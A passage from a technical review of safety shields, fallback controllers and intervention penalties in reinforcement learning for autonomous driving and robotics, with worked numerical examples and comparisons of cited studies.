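These guarantees depend on exactly predictable motion and accurate perception. Other drivers are less predictable than a cart-pole system, so a shield for traffic needs assumptions about their behavior, like those of Kamran and colleagues.

A shield can raise false alarms even when its predictions are perfect. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that the check judges an action by whether the backup would be safe after it, so it may override a policy that would have stayed safe by itself. Suppose a car at 14 m/s begins to change lanes 25 metres behind a stopped van and will be clear of the van after 1.5 seconds, with 4 metres to spare. The backup brakes at 7 m/s² and needs 14 metres to stop. After about 0.8 seconds, the car is 14 metres from the van and not yet clear of it. Braking any later would not prevent a crash, so the shield interrupts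 a lane change that would have worked.

A related method, gatekeeper, avoids this by also considering later handovers. It looks for the longest time $T_S$ for which the car could follow the policy and then switch safely to the backup:

$$T_S^* = \max\{T_S \in [0,T_H] : \text{policy for } T_S\text{, then backup, stays safe and recovers}\}$$

The horizon $T_H$ limits the search. In the example, gatekeeper would find that the car can follow the policy for 1.5 seconds and then brake safely in the next lane. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. However, its decision depends on predictions further ahead. If another car suddenly enters the free lane halfway through the manoeuvre, the car may no longer be able to brake safely.

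### Estimated risk and uncertainty

The rules so far need a model of how the car and traffic move. Neural networks can instead estimate whether an action is risky, or whether the situation differs too much from their training data.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks to estimate the action values $Q(s,a)$ for a truck on a simulated three-lane motorway. The networks started from different random weights, learned from partly different data and each included a fixed random component. They therefore tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree elsewhere. Hoel and colleagues measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean:

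$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_{10}(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_{10}(s,a)}$$

After about four million training steps, this measure settled near 0.01 for the chosen actions, so the limit was set at 0.02. The truck takes the action with the highest average value among those whose measure is below the limit. If no action qualifies, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

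Hoel and colleagues then tested situations that never occurred in training:

- **A stopped vehicle.** The truck approached at 25 m/s and had no room to change lanes. Disagreement rose above the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the sensor range of 200 metres, and the truck stopped in time. It needed about 78 metres to brake. An ordinary DQN policy braked too late and crashed.
- **A speeding vehicle.** A car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. The networks disagreed about changing lanes but agreed about slowing gently, so the truck waited until the car had passed. The DQN policy changed lanes and caused a crash.
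- **Oncoming traffic.** Disagreement exceeded 0.2, ten times the limit.

An uncertainty trigger can act long before a collision is near, because an unfamiliar object may raise the uncertainty estimate. It also raises false alarms for unusual but harmless objects. Hoel and colleagues switched the trigger off in their tests of ordinary driving, so they don't report how often it would brake unnecessarily. It misses a danger if all ten networks agree on a wrong estimate. A follow-up by Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), applied the method to intersections, where it removed all collisions in situations like those in training and most collisions in others.

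Uncertainty is different from danger, since a network can be certain that an action will end badly. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses both as triggers for robots that learn on real hardware. A single network estimates the risk of a future safety violation and how well its training data support that estimate. If either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot to a safer position. *SEVI* sets the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts for each task.

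In one task, a robot arm inserted a USB connector while avoiding parts of a circuit board. The trigger detected 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions and gave false alarms in 14% of safe ones. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, it detected only 57% of unsafe attempts and gave false alarms in 9% of safe ones. It also gave slightly earlier warnings than a network that estimated only risk.

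During three-hour training sessions, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events with both the risk and uncertainty triggers, 32 when the same system used only the risk trigger, and 56 without a recovery policy. In two simulated tasks, adding the uncertainty trigger reduced unsafe events from 234 to 154 and from 360 to 310. These results support using both triggers, but they come from robot arms, where a failed attempt is far less dangerous than a missed hazard at motorway speed. Shithil and Liu don't claim that the system is guaranteed to prevent violations.

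A value estimate can also help prevent a different failure, not reaching the destination. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use such an estimate to choose at each step between a learned policy and a fallback that provably reaches a goal. Their method does not check for collisions, and emergency braking could not be its fallback because stopping doesn't bring a car to its destination.

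### Giving control back

Most of these rules return control as soon as the check passes. Under RSS, the duty to brake ends when the gap is safe again. Bastani's shield returns control to the policy as soon as it can, so a braking car doesn't have to stop completely first. The SEVI robot resumes its task when the proposed actions fall below both thresholds.

Giving control back to the policy as soon as the situation is safe again can cause rapid switching. If the policy keeps accelerating towards a slower car, the fallback brakes until the gap is just large enough, the policy accelerates, and the fallback soon brakes again. Shithil and Liu report repeated switching near failure boundaries early in training, when the policy still proposes many unacceptable actions. The switching became less frequent as the policy improved.

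One remedy is to use different limits for taking over and giving back control. For example, the fallback could take over when the gap falls below 31.6 metres and keep control until the gap reaches 36 metres. Another is to give control back only after the policy's proposals have all passed the check for a minimum period, such as one second. This period should not be too long. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 14 m/s stops in two seconds, so if the fallback brakes constantly, a two-second period would make every intervention at city speed end in a full stop. A fallback that eases off the brake and follows the car ahead would avoid this.

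Zhou and colleagues similarly use a waiting period to delay the return to less cautious filtering. Their filter normally discards prediction models that fit recent driving poorly. If prediction errors suddenly increase, it restores all the models and keeps them for at least 20 steps, or two seconds. The policy can keep driving during this period. Their component tests don't isolate the effect of the waiting period.

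Both remedies give the switch a memory. Whether the fallback acts then depends on the state $s_t$, the proposed action $a_t$ and a stored value $m_t$, such as the time left in the quiet period:

$$I_t = I(s_t, a_t, m_t)$$

If the policy cannot observe $m_t$, the penalty $-p\,I_t$ is no longer a function of what it observes and does. Suppose a car has a large gap ahead and the policy proposes to accelerate gently. In normal driving, the car carries out the action without penalty. Half a second after an intervention, the same action in the same traffic incurs a penalty of 10 because the fallback is still in control. If this happens in one in ten such situations, the policy learns an average penalty of 1, which is wrong in both cases. The car's motion also becomes inconsistent, because the same action sometimes leads to acceleration and sometimes to braking.

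The usual solution is to add $m_t$ to the policy's input, for example as the active controller and the seconds until control returns. A policy that receives several past observations, such as Kamran and colleagues' policy, could infer some of this information from recent braking. The same issue affects gatekeeper, which stores the permitted time $T_S^*$ and counts it down between checks, so two identical traffic situations can have different controllers depending on how much time is left.

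### When no action passes

A switching rule also needs a plan for when every proposed action fails. In that case, the truck in the motorway tests brakes firmly in its lane, and the cruise-control filter applies maximum braking. Zhou and colleagues note that maximum braking may not satisfy the conditions behind their safety analysis. On a steep slope, for example, it may still leave too small a gap.

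Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, replace the single last resort with an ordered ladder of fallbacks. The robot tries each step in turn until one succeeds:

1. **Stop.** It performs a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. **Recover.** It reverses along its recent path to the last state in which an acceptable action existed.
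3. **Replan.** It generates more candidate actions over a shorter period and checks them again.
4. **Escalate.** It asks a human to take over remotely and saves the recorded data.

This order suits a slow robot that can safely stand still. A car on a road can rarely reverse, and stopping in live traffic creates a new danger. The system could instead try another acceptable action from the policy first, then moderate braking or an emergency exit, and brake fully only if nothing gentler works. After a full stop, it could move the car to the shoulder if the way is clear, or call for help.

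Zhong and colleagues use a learned model to rank candidate actions by progress and risk, but fixed physical constraints determine which actions are allowed. A poor risk estimate can therefore lead to a bad choice among the allowed actions, but not to a forbidden one. In 600 simulated episodes with a robot arm, adding the learned ranking to the constraints raised task success by 7 percentage points and reduced the share of missed collisions from 21% to 14%. They describe this as a comparison "at matched recall", which is puzzling because recall normally means the share of collisions detected, which should have risen as the share missed fell.

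They also recommend reporting how often the robot reaches each step of the ladder alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly can have few collisions and still be useless. For a car, these counts would distinguish occasional gentle corrections from repeated emergency stops, which the total number of interventions would not.

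## Ways to charge a fallback in the reward

Once the switching logic signals that the fallback has acted, the designer can leave the reward unchanged, subtract a penalty for every time step under the fallback, subtract one penalty per takeover, or end the episode. A graded penalty starts earlier, while the car is still approaching the conditions that trigger the fallback.

These methods can be compared using the same stop. A car drives at 10 m/s on a 1 km trip and earns 0.1 points per metre, or 100 points for the whole trip. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², stopping the car in two seconds and 10 metres.

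### No explicit charge

Without an explicit penalty for the fallback, the stop lowers the return only through lost speed and comfort. If the car then accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs five seconds to regain its speed, and by then it is 35 metres behind a car that never braked. In an episode of fixed length, that lost distance lowers the return by 3.5 points. If the episode lasts until the car arrives, the car still covers the full kilometre and its undiscounted return doesn't change, so only discounting penalises the delay. At ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, all later rewards arrive 35 steps late and lose about 30% of their value.

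The advantage of this arrangement is that a false alarm lowers the reward only through the time and comfort it wastes. But the reduction also depends on how well the fallback drives. If the fallback slows the car to 8 m/s and follows the vehicle ahead, the policy loses almost no reward and has little reason to learn to follow that vehicle itself.

### A charge for every time step

The left-turn controller of Aksjonov and Kyrki used this form, with 25 points for each step under the emergency brake. If $p$ is the penalty per step, $f$ the number of steps per second, $v$ the speed at takeover and $b$ the deceleration, a full stop costs

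$$p f\,\frac{v}{b}$$

before discounting. The same two-second stop therefore costs 500 points in a simulation that runs at 10 steps per second (10 Hz) and 2,500 points at 50 Hz.

| Braking from 10 m/s | Duration | 10 Hz, undiscounted | 10 Hz, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 50 Hz, undiscounted | 50 Hz, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 5 m/s² | 2 s | 500 | 455 | 2,500 | 1,585 |
| at 2.5 m/s² | 4 s | 1,000 | 828 | 5,000 | 2,165 |

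Discounting narrows the gap between the totals at the two frequencies, but only because a factor of 0.99 per step discounts much more steeply per second at 50 Hz. To keep the total penalty the same, the designer has to convert both the penalty per step and the discount factor. At 50 Hz, a penalty of 5 per step and a discount factor of about 0.998 give a total of 453, close to the original 455.

When a fallback is penalized at every step, the total penalty depends on the step length, which varies widely between studies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, collects the training details of ten driving papers, whose step lengths include 33 milliseconds and 2 seconds. With a penalty of 25 per step, a two-second stop would lose about 1,500 points at the shorter step length and 25 at the longer one. Some programs also repeat each action for several simulator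 steps. One of the ten papers computes the reward every 100 milliseconds but lets the policy act only every 400. In such a program, the same stop would lose 500 points if the penalty applies per simulator step and 125 if it applies per decision.

As the table shows, braking half as hard doubles the undiscounted penalty, so a per-step term favours short, hard interventions over long, gentle ones. The policy can indirectly influence how hard the fallback has to brake. Suppose the fallback brakes just hard enough to stop before an obstacle. When it takes over at 20 metres from the obstacle, it brakes at 2.5 m/s² and the policy loses 1,000 points at 10 Hz. When it takes over at 10 metres, it brakes at 5 m/s² and the policy loses 500. If the switching rule allows either, the policy gets a smaller penalty by delaying the takeover, which makes the stop harsher for passengers.

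A per-step charge is useful during the intervention. If the switching logic returns control as soon as the policy proposes an acceptable action, the policy can end the charge early by learning to propose braking.

### A charge for every takeover

A designer can instead charge only at the moment when the fallback takes over:

$$-p\,I_t\,(1 - I_{t-1})$$

The reward term is $-p$ if the fallback acts at the current step but did not act at the previous one, and zero otherwise. The total penalty therefore depends little on the simulation frequency. A gentle four-second stop and a hard two-second stop receive the same penalty. A tenth-of-a-second tap on the brake receives it too, which may be too large a penalty for a small correction.

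The total penalty from a charge per takeover depends on how the switch hands back control. Suppose $p$ is 500 and the fallback brakes in five bursts of 0.2 seconds with short gaps between them. The policy loses 2,500 points, five times as many as for one complete stop. Under the per-step charge at 10 Hz, the same bursts would deduct 250 points, half as many as the stop. A charge per takeover therefore discourages rapid switching, but it can also discourage recovery, because extending an intervention adds no penalty while a second one deducts another 500 points. In difficult traffic, the policy may earn the most reward by continuing to propose unacceptable actions until the fallback has stopped the car completely.

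The term also depends on the previous step, so the policy's input should include whether the fallback is already active, as it should for a switch with memory.

### A charge that ends the episode

The harshest penalty treats a takeover by the fallback as the end of the drive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) do this only in the training data. When their policy proposes an action that is too risky, a backup policy guides the machine to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the policy entered a state it can never leave and got a reward of −1. They tested the method, called SAILR, on simulated robotics tasks.

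Ending the episode adds a hidden penalty, because the policy also loses all the reward it would have collected later. This loss can be far larger than the stated penalty. In a driving reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka that Knox and colleagues list, a collision subtracts 10 points, which the car regains in about a fifth of a second at 5 m/s. The collision also ends the episode, and losing the reward from the rest of the drive deters collisions more than the 10-point penalty does.

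The hidden penalty shrinks as the car nears its destination. On the example trip, a takeover after 100 metres forfeits 90 points, while one after 900 metres forfeits 10. If the simulator actually resets the car, the policy also isn't trained on what follows an intervention, such as moving off again from a standstill in traffic.

A more serious problem is that the policy can gain by triggering the fallback when continuing would earn negative reward. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 0.1 points per step to encourage fast driving, as in two of the ten papers, and the car is stuck in a long queue. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted penalty for waiting is up to $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points. If a takeover ends the episode with a penalty of 5, the policy can accelerate towards the car in front, let the fallback stop it, and lose 5 points instead of nearly 10. A collision penalty would not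 prevent this, because there is no crash.

A larger penalty removes the incentive, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains an argument for how large it must be. The paper is about unsafe states, but the reasoning also fits takeovers that end an episode. The policy remains in the unsafe state forever and receives $-C$ at every step. A safe action must score higher even if it earns only the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$ from then on. An unsafe action may earn the highest reward $r_{\max}$ for up to $H$ steps before the unsafe state is reached. Comparing the two returns gives

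$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

If the reward in the queue ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 per step and the takeover comes at most 20 steps after the bad decision, $C$ must exceed about 0.145, which equals a single penalty of 14.5 points. The penalty must exceed 10 because the policy can collect some reward before the takeover and because discounting reduces a later penalty. Raising it much further may lengthen training, a risk that *ROSARL* (2023) notes for penalties that are too large.

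Wagener and colleagues avoid the trap by a different route. All their ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so continuing can never score below zero, and a takeover at −1 is always worse. Their analysis also puts a limit on what false alarms can cost. If $P$ is the probability that a good comparison policy would trigger an intervention, the trained policy's return falls short of that policy's by at most

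$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error left by imperfect training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $P = 1\%$, the first term is 2 points out of a possible 100. If the intervention rule is so cautious that good driving triggers it half the time, the limit rises to 100 and no longer guarantees anything.

### A charge that grows near the trigger

All the forms so far treat a car that just avoids a takeover like one that was never close to it. A graded charge distinguishes them. In the driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues review, the usual version depends on time-to-collision (TTC):

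$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} -f(TTC) & \text{if } TTC < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is either a constant or 1/TTC, which rises as the danger grows. With a threshold $t$ of two seconds, the penalty starts at 20 metres for a car approaching a stationary van at 10 m/s. The value of 1/TTC is 0.5 at that point and 1 at 10 metres, where the fallback must brake. The policy is therefore penalised for one second before the takeover, while its own actions still control the car. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining such a term with a separate penalty for collisions.

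If the penalty depends on the distance left after an emergency stop, a car waiting 2 metres behind a queue is penalised at every step, although it is doing nothing wrong. The policy would learn to leave a long gap or avoid queues. A penalty based on time to collision (TTC) doesn't apply to a stationary car, because the car isn't closing the gap. For a similar reason, the reviewers consider TTC more suitable than the distance or time gap to the car ahead, which can be small without any need for an immediate response.

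A graded penalty can still reduce the reward for safe driving close to other traffic, and the policy may incur it without triggering the fallback. With some safety filters, the penalty can also be proportional to how much the filter changed the action, but it then applies only when the filter intervenes.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide learning but are not part of the actual goal, and it can go wrong in ways the designer did not expect. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

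Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a drive, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the potential is zero at the end, only the potential of the first state remains. That amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy remains the best. Klassen shows that the action values change from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which does not change the ranking of actions in any state. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

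A warning zone around the fallback's trigger could have a potential of −10 inside and 0 outside. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy loses 9.9 points on entering, gains 0.1 for each further step inside, and gains 10 on leaving. The discounted sum of these adjustments is exactly zero however long the car stays. If the zone does lead to trouble, the policy learns this early, but the adjustments give it no lasting reason to avoid the zone.

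An intervention penalty does not cancel out in this way. Even if the car brakes, stops and returns to its old speed in equivalent traffic, the policy still loses $p$ points. The penalty also depends on the action the policy proposed, not just on the states before and after. It therefore generally changes which policy is best, which is usually what the designer wants. In the earlier delivery-van example, a reward for distance alone slightly favoured the car that left the braking to the fallback, and adding a potential could not reverse that order.

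An optimal policy that never triggers the fallback stays optimal when a penalty is added, because the penalty lowers only the returns of policies that do trigger it. False alarms make it less likely that an optimal policy avoids the fallback. If the best way through a junction triggers an unnecessary intervention, a large enough penalty makes a slower way optimal.

### Testing the penalty with sanity checks

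In a 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for finding faults in a reward and apply them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. One check is whether the reward ranks two outcomes as people would. For this check, the researchers compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

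Another check is to find the crash rate below which driving scores higher than staying parked. Among the nine rewards, the lowest such rate was 4,666 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, which they exempt from real-world standards. These figures describe the rewards, and the trained policies may crash less often.

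Both checks also work for an intervention penalty. Take the example trip with 25 points per step at 10 Hz, and add a collision penalty of 200:

| Drive | Score |
|---|---|
| Trip without an intervention | 100 |
| Car stays parked | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 50 − 200 = −150 |
| Complete trip with one two-second emergency stop | 100 − 500 = −400 |

The reward ranks not travelling at all above arriving after one hard stop, and a crash above the hard stop. Most passengers would reverse the first ranking, and anyone would reverse the second. The fallback prevents the crashes it checks for, but the wrong ranking can still matter for other crashes. For example, a policy might swerve towards a car alongside to avoid triggering a brake that responds only to hazards ahead.

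An emergency stop subtracts 500 points and a kilometre adds 100, so driving beats staying parked only if the car averages more than 5 km per stop. At 50 Hz, with the same penalty per step, this threshold rises to 25 km. An untrained policy may trigger the fallback every few hundred metres, and the easiest way for it to increase its reward is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues discuss this danger for collision penalties and suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves.

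Three of the other checks concern how designers build and report rewards:

- **Shaping.** Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded particular behaviour, such as staying near the lane centre, instead of outcomes. Of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, none separated these terms from the true goal. An intervention penalty belongs to the true goal if takeovers are themselves harmful, for example because they frighten passengers or invite rear-end crashes. If its only purpose is to speed up learning, it is shaping, and the designer should justify its effect on the final policy.
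- **Redundancy.** Two terms may measure the same outcome. An emergency stop can incur an intervention penalty, a hard-braking penalty and a loss of speed reward, and the designer may not notice how large the total is.
- **Missing details.** Only one of ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. Without all four, a reader cannot tell what a penalty of 25 means.

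### Near-collisions and comfort in CaRL

A recent driving reward avoids adding penalties almost entirely. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, train a policy with PPO and reward it only for the share of the route it completes:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each factor $p_t$ is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and smaller if it doesn't. A serious infraction, such as a collision or running a red light, ends the episode. The final penalty $T$ is 1 for these two infractions and 0 for all others, while a full route earns 100 points. Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small so that a policy early in training, which crashes often, still gains by starting to drive. Apart from $T$, the reward is never negative, which largely removes the incentive to end an episode early.

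CaRL has no fallback, but it penalizes near-collisions. At each step, the program projects all road users forward for one second at constant speed. If the car's outline would overlap another, the program multiplies the car's progress by 0.5. In the CARLA simulator, this factor lasts for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. A factor that lasted only one step would not penalize a stationary car, which has no progress to halve. On the example trip, 50 seconds at 10 m/s cover half the route, so the car loses up to 25 points for one near-collision. A designer could penalize a takeover by a fallback in the same way.

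Discounting makes waiting unattractive, even though a car that stands still for 50 seconds has no progress to lose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value.

Hard braking falls under a comfort factor with six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. Each limit the car exceeds takes away a twelfth of its progress reward, so the factor never drops below 0.5. Jaeger and colleagues keep the factor above zero because an untrained policy can't drive smoothly and would otherwise earn nothing. No human reference values exist for the vehicles in CARLA, so the braking limit there is 20 m/s², which is harder than ordinary cars can brake. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the limit comes from human driving and is about 4 m/s². The example stop at 5 m/s² would break the limit in nuPlan but not in CARLA.

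Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one from Roach, an earlier planner that adds up rewards for matching a desired speed, position and direction. They used CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions. When each network update used 256 recorded steps, cars trained with Roach's reward scored 34 and those trained with CaRL's scored 21. With 1,024 steps, the scores were 2 for Roach's reward and 38 for CaRL's. Many cars trained with Roach's reward didn't move, since standing still in the right place already earned the position and direction rewards. Each figure averages five training runs, which is far better evidence than a single run, but the comparison is between complete rewards, so it doesn't show the effect of the near-collision factor alone.

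They also tried adding the terms for near-collisions, comfort and speed limits instead of multiplying them. With this change and twice as much training, the overall nuPlan score in recorded traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9, and the comfort score rose from 89 to 97. In preliminary tests in CARLA, adding the terms made driving worse, because a parked car gets full scores for comfort, speed and distance from danger. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it cannot begin by standing still.

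GIGAFLOW, another system from 2025, keeps the reward terms separate but randomizes their weights during training and gives the weights to the policy as an input. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this produces a strong driver but may require more training, since one network has to learn many driving styles. The weight of an intervention penalty could be one of those inputs, which would let the designer adjust how strongly the policy avoids the fallback without retraining it.

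## How large the penalty should be

The size of an intervention penalty determines how much risk of an intervention a policy accepts in exchange for progress. Suppose a car waits at a junction, and pulling out now instead of waiting gains a reward of $g$. With probability $p$, pulling out triggers an intervention, which costs a penalty $L$ and lost progress worth $c$. The average benefit of pulling out is $g - p(L+c)$, which is positive when

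$$p < \frac{g}{L+c}$$

A policy that maximises its expected return pulls out when the probability of an intervention is below this break-even value and waits when it is above. With $g = 1$ and $c = 0$, the policy accepts interventions in up to 10% of cases if the penalty is 10, and in up to 1% if the penalty is 100. If each intervention also loses 10 points of progress, the 10% limit falls to 5%.

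Here $L$ is the total penalty for one intervention. If the designer applies a penalty at every time step, $L$ is the discounted sum of those penalties over the stop.

$p$ is the probability of an intervention, not of a crash. Suppose a cautious switching rule raises a false alarm in 3% of harmless crossings. With $g = 1$ and $L = 100$, the policy will avoid harmless crossings.

### Waiting forever and timeout penalties

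If even the best gap carries some risk of an intervention, a large enough penalty makes it optimal never to cross. At a blind corner, for example, the switching logic might override 5% of even the most careful crossings because it must assume that a hidden car is approaching. With $g = 1$ and $c = 0$, any penalty above 20 then makes every crossing score below zero on average, while waiting at the line scores zero, so the policy waits forever.

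A timeout penalty $T$, which the car receives if it has not crossed by a deadline, discourages waiting. If the only alternative to crossing now is to wait until the deadline, crossing earns the original reward and avoids the penalty, so the break-even probability rises to $(g+T)/(L+c)$. With $L = 100$, the policy crosses at the blind corner despite the 5% risk once $T$ exceeds 4.

Discounting weakens a timeout penalty when the deadline is far away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 steps left, the penalty keeps only 13% of its weight, so it must be about 30 to have the same effect as an undiscounted penalty of 4. But 20 steps before the deadline, that same penalty is worth about 25 points, and a policy that observes the remaining time would accept a 25% risk of an intervention to avoid it. A penalty of 0.04 for every step of waiting avoids this increase in risk-taking near the deadline, because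 its discounted total is 4 points however long the car has already waited.

Either kind of penalty encourages the policy to take risky gaps as well as safe ones. Kamran and colleagues cite an earlier intersection study by Isele and colleagues in which higher timeout penalties produced a faster but riskier policy.

### A penalty of 1 with adjustable caution

Kamran and colleagues trained policies to cross and merge at intersections with blocked views, using the stop-or-exit check described earlier. Their reward has only two non-zero values:

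$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the car reaches its goal} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the action fails the safety check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1. During training, an intervention also ends the episode, so the policy can no longer earn the goal reward. Only discounting penalises waiting.

A penalty that seems small can be fairly strict, because waiting reduces the return only slightly. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the car could cross safely after waiting three seconds, or ten decisions. Crossing now instead gains $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.096 points. An intervention incurs the penalty of $\lambda = 1$ and forfeits the goal reward of 1, so crossing now is better only if the probability of an intervention is below about 4.8%. With $\lambda = 10$, the threshold would be about 0.9%.

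Kamran and colleagues argue that no single $\lambda$ works well everywhere, because the policy behaves properly only in traffic and sensor conditions like those in training. Their solution is to learn the whole distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. They use an implicit quantile network (IQN), which estimates the return at any chosen percentile. The car then ranks its actions by the conditional value-at-risk:

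$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \le F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the return and $F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the value below which a share $\alpha$ of the returns lies. The measure is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of returns. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ it covers only the worst fifth.

Suppose pulling out returns 0.9 if it works and −1 if the fallback takes over, which happens 10% of the time, while waiting reliably returns 0.6. Pulling out returns 0.71 on average, so at $\alpha = 1$ the car pulls out. At $\alpha = 0.2$, only the worst 20% of outcomes count. Half of these are interventions, which brings the average down to −0.05, so the car waits. In a simple choice like this, the break-even probability of an intervention is proportional to $\alpha$, so here it falls from about 16% to 3%. A lower $\alpha$ therefore works like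 a larger penalty, but the operator can change it while the car is driving, without retraining. To prepare the network for this, Kamran and colleagues drew a random $\alpha$ for each training episode.

The experiments compared IQN with two baselines that used the same safety check: a DQN policy with the same reward and $\lambda = 1$, and a rule-based policy that always chose the fastest action that passed the check. The learned policies trained on more than 1,000 scenarios, for over 300,000 steps in total. The table shows the average crossing time in seconds, followed by the interference score, for which lower is better. "Noise" is the standard deviation of the error in measured distance, and "yielding" is the share of other drivers who give way.

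| Policy | No noise, 30% yielding | 2 m noise, 30% yielding | 2 m noise, 70% yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest setting | 9.8 / 25 | 8.8 / 43 | 9.9 / 33 |
| IQN, most comfortable setting | 11.7 / 10 | 11.1 / 26 | 12.2 / 19 |
| DQN | 20.0 / 11 | 21.4 / 14 | 21.3 / 20 |
| Rule-based | 7.7 / 84 | 7.8 / 92 | 7.7 / 103 |

Kamran and colleagues report crossings 8 seconds faster than DQN's and 83% less safety interference than with the rule-based policy. They measure interference by summing the squares of the emergency jerk commands and dividing by the number of episodes, so one command at 5 m/s³ counts as much as four at 2.5 m/s³. A lower score can therefore mean fewer interventions, shorter ones or gentler ones.

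The comparison also favours IQN because Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ and reported the best one for each measure, whereas DQN had a single setting. DQN was the slowest of all the policies, which is hard to explain by its attitude to risk. It ranks actions by their average return, as IQN does at $\alpha = 1$, so IQN should be more cautious than DQN at low $\alpha$. Some of the 8 seconds may therefore come from better learning rather than adjustable caution.

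Training used a distance noise of 1 metre and a speed noise of 2 m/s. Kamran and colleagues report that the IQN policy still drove reliably when both were doubled. They also measured interference at noise levels up to five times those used in training. IQN's interference rose with the noise, but a lower $\alpha$ reduced it. DQN's interference stayed low at every noise level, but its crossings took about twice as long.

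### When the learner operates the switch

A larger penalty can also make a system less safe, depending on what is being trained. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. An ordinary autopilot flew the drone, and the fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute. The switching logic learned when to deploy the parachute, making a decision at each step. It lost 1 point if the drone left the box and an adjustable amount, here called $k$, if it deployed the parachute.

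Ignoring discounting, deploying the parachute is better when $q > k$, where $q$ is the probability that the drone will leave the box without it. With $k = 0.1$, the switch should act once the risk exceeds 10%, and with $k = 0.5$ only once it exceeds 50%. A larger penalty leads to fewer unnecessary deployments but more flights that leave the box.

Kamran and colleagues cite this study as showing that higher penalties encourage more conservative behaviour, but Lazarus and colleagues describe the opposite relationship. In the intersection system, the learner drives the car and can avoid the penalty by approaching more carefully. The drone's switch has no control over how the autopilot flies, so it can avoid the penalty only by leaving the parachute closed.

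Random wind pushed the unprotected drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. Lazarus and colleagues trained switches with different values of $k$ and compared them with a simple rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary. When both deployed the parachute equally often, the learned switches kept the drone inside the box more often. The learned switches could use the drone's velocity and the wind as well as the distance.

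Training failed at first because the switch opened the parachute in every episode. Learning algorithms often try random actions, and opening a parachute cannot be undone. If 1% of decisions are random and half of those deploy it, only about 8% of 500-step flights avoid a random deployment. Training therefore rarely included a completed mission. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first training the switch on flights controlled by the fixed-distance rule.

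### Penalties that are provably large enough

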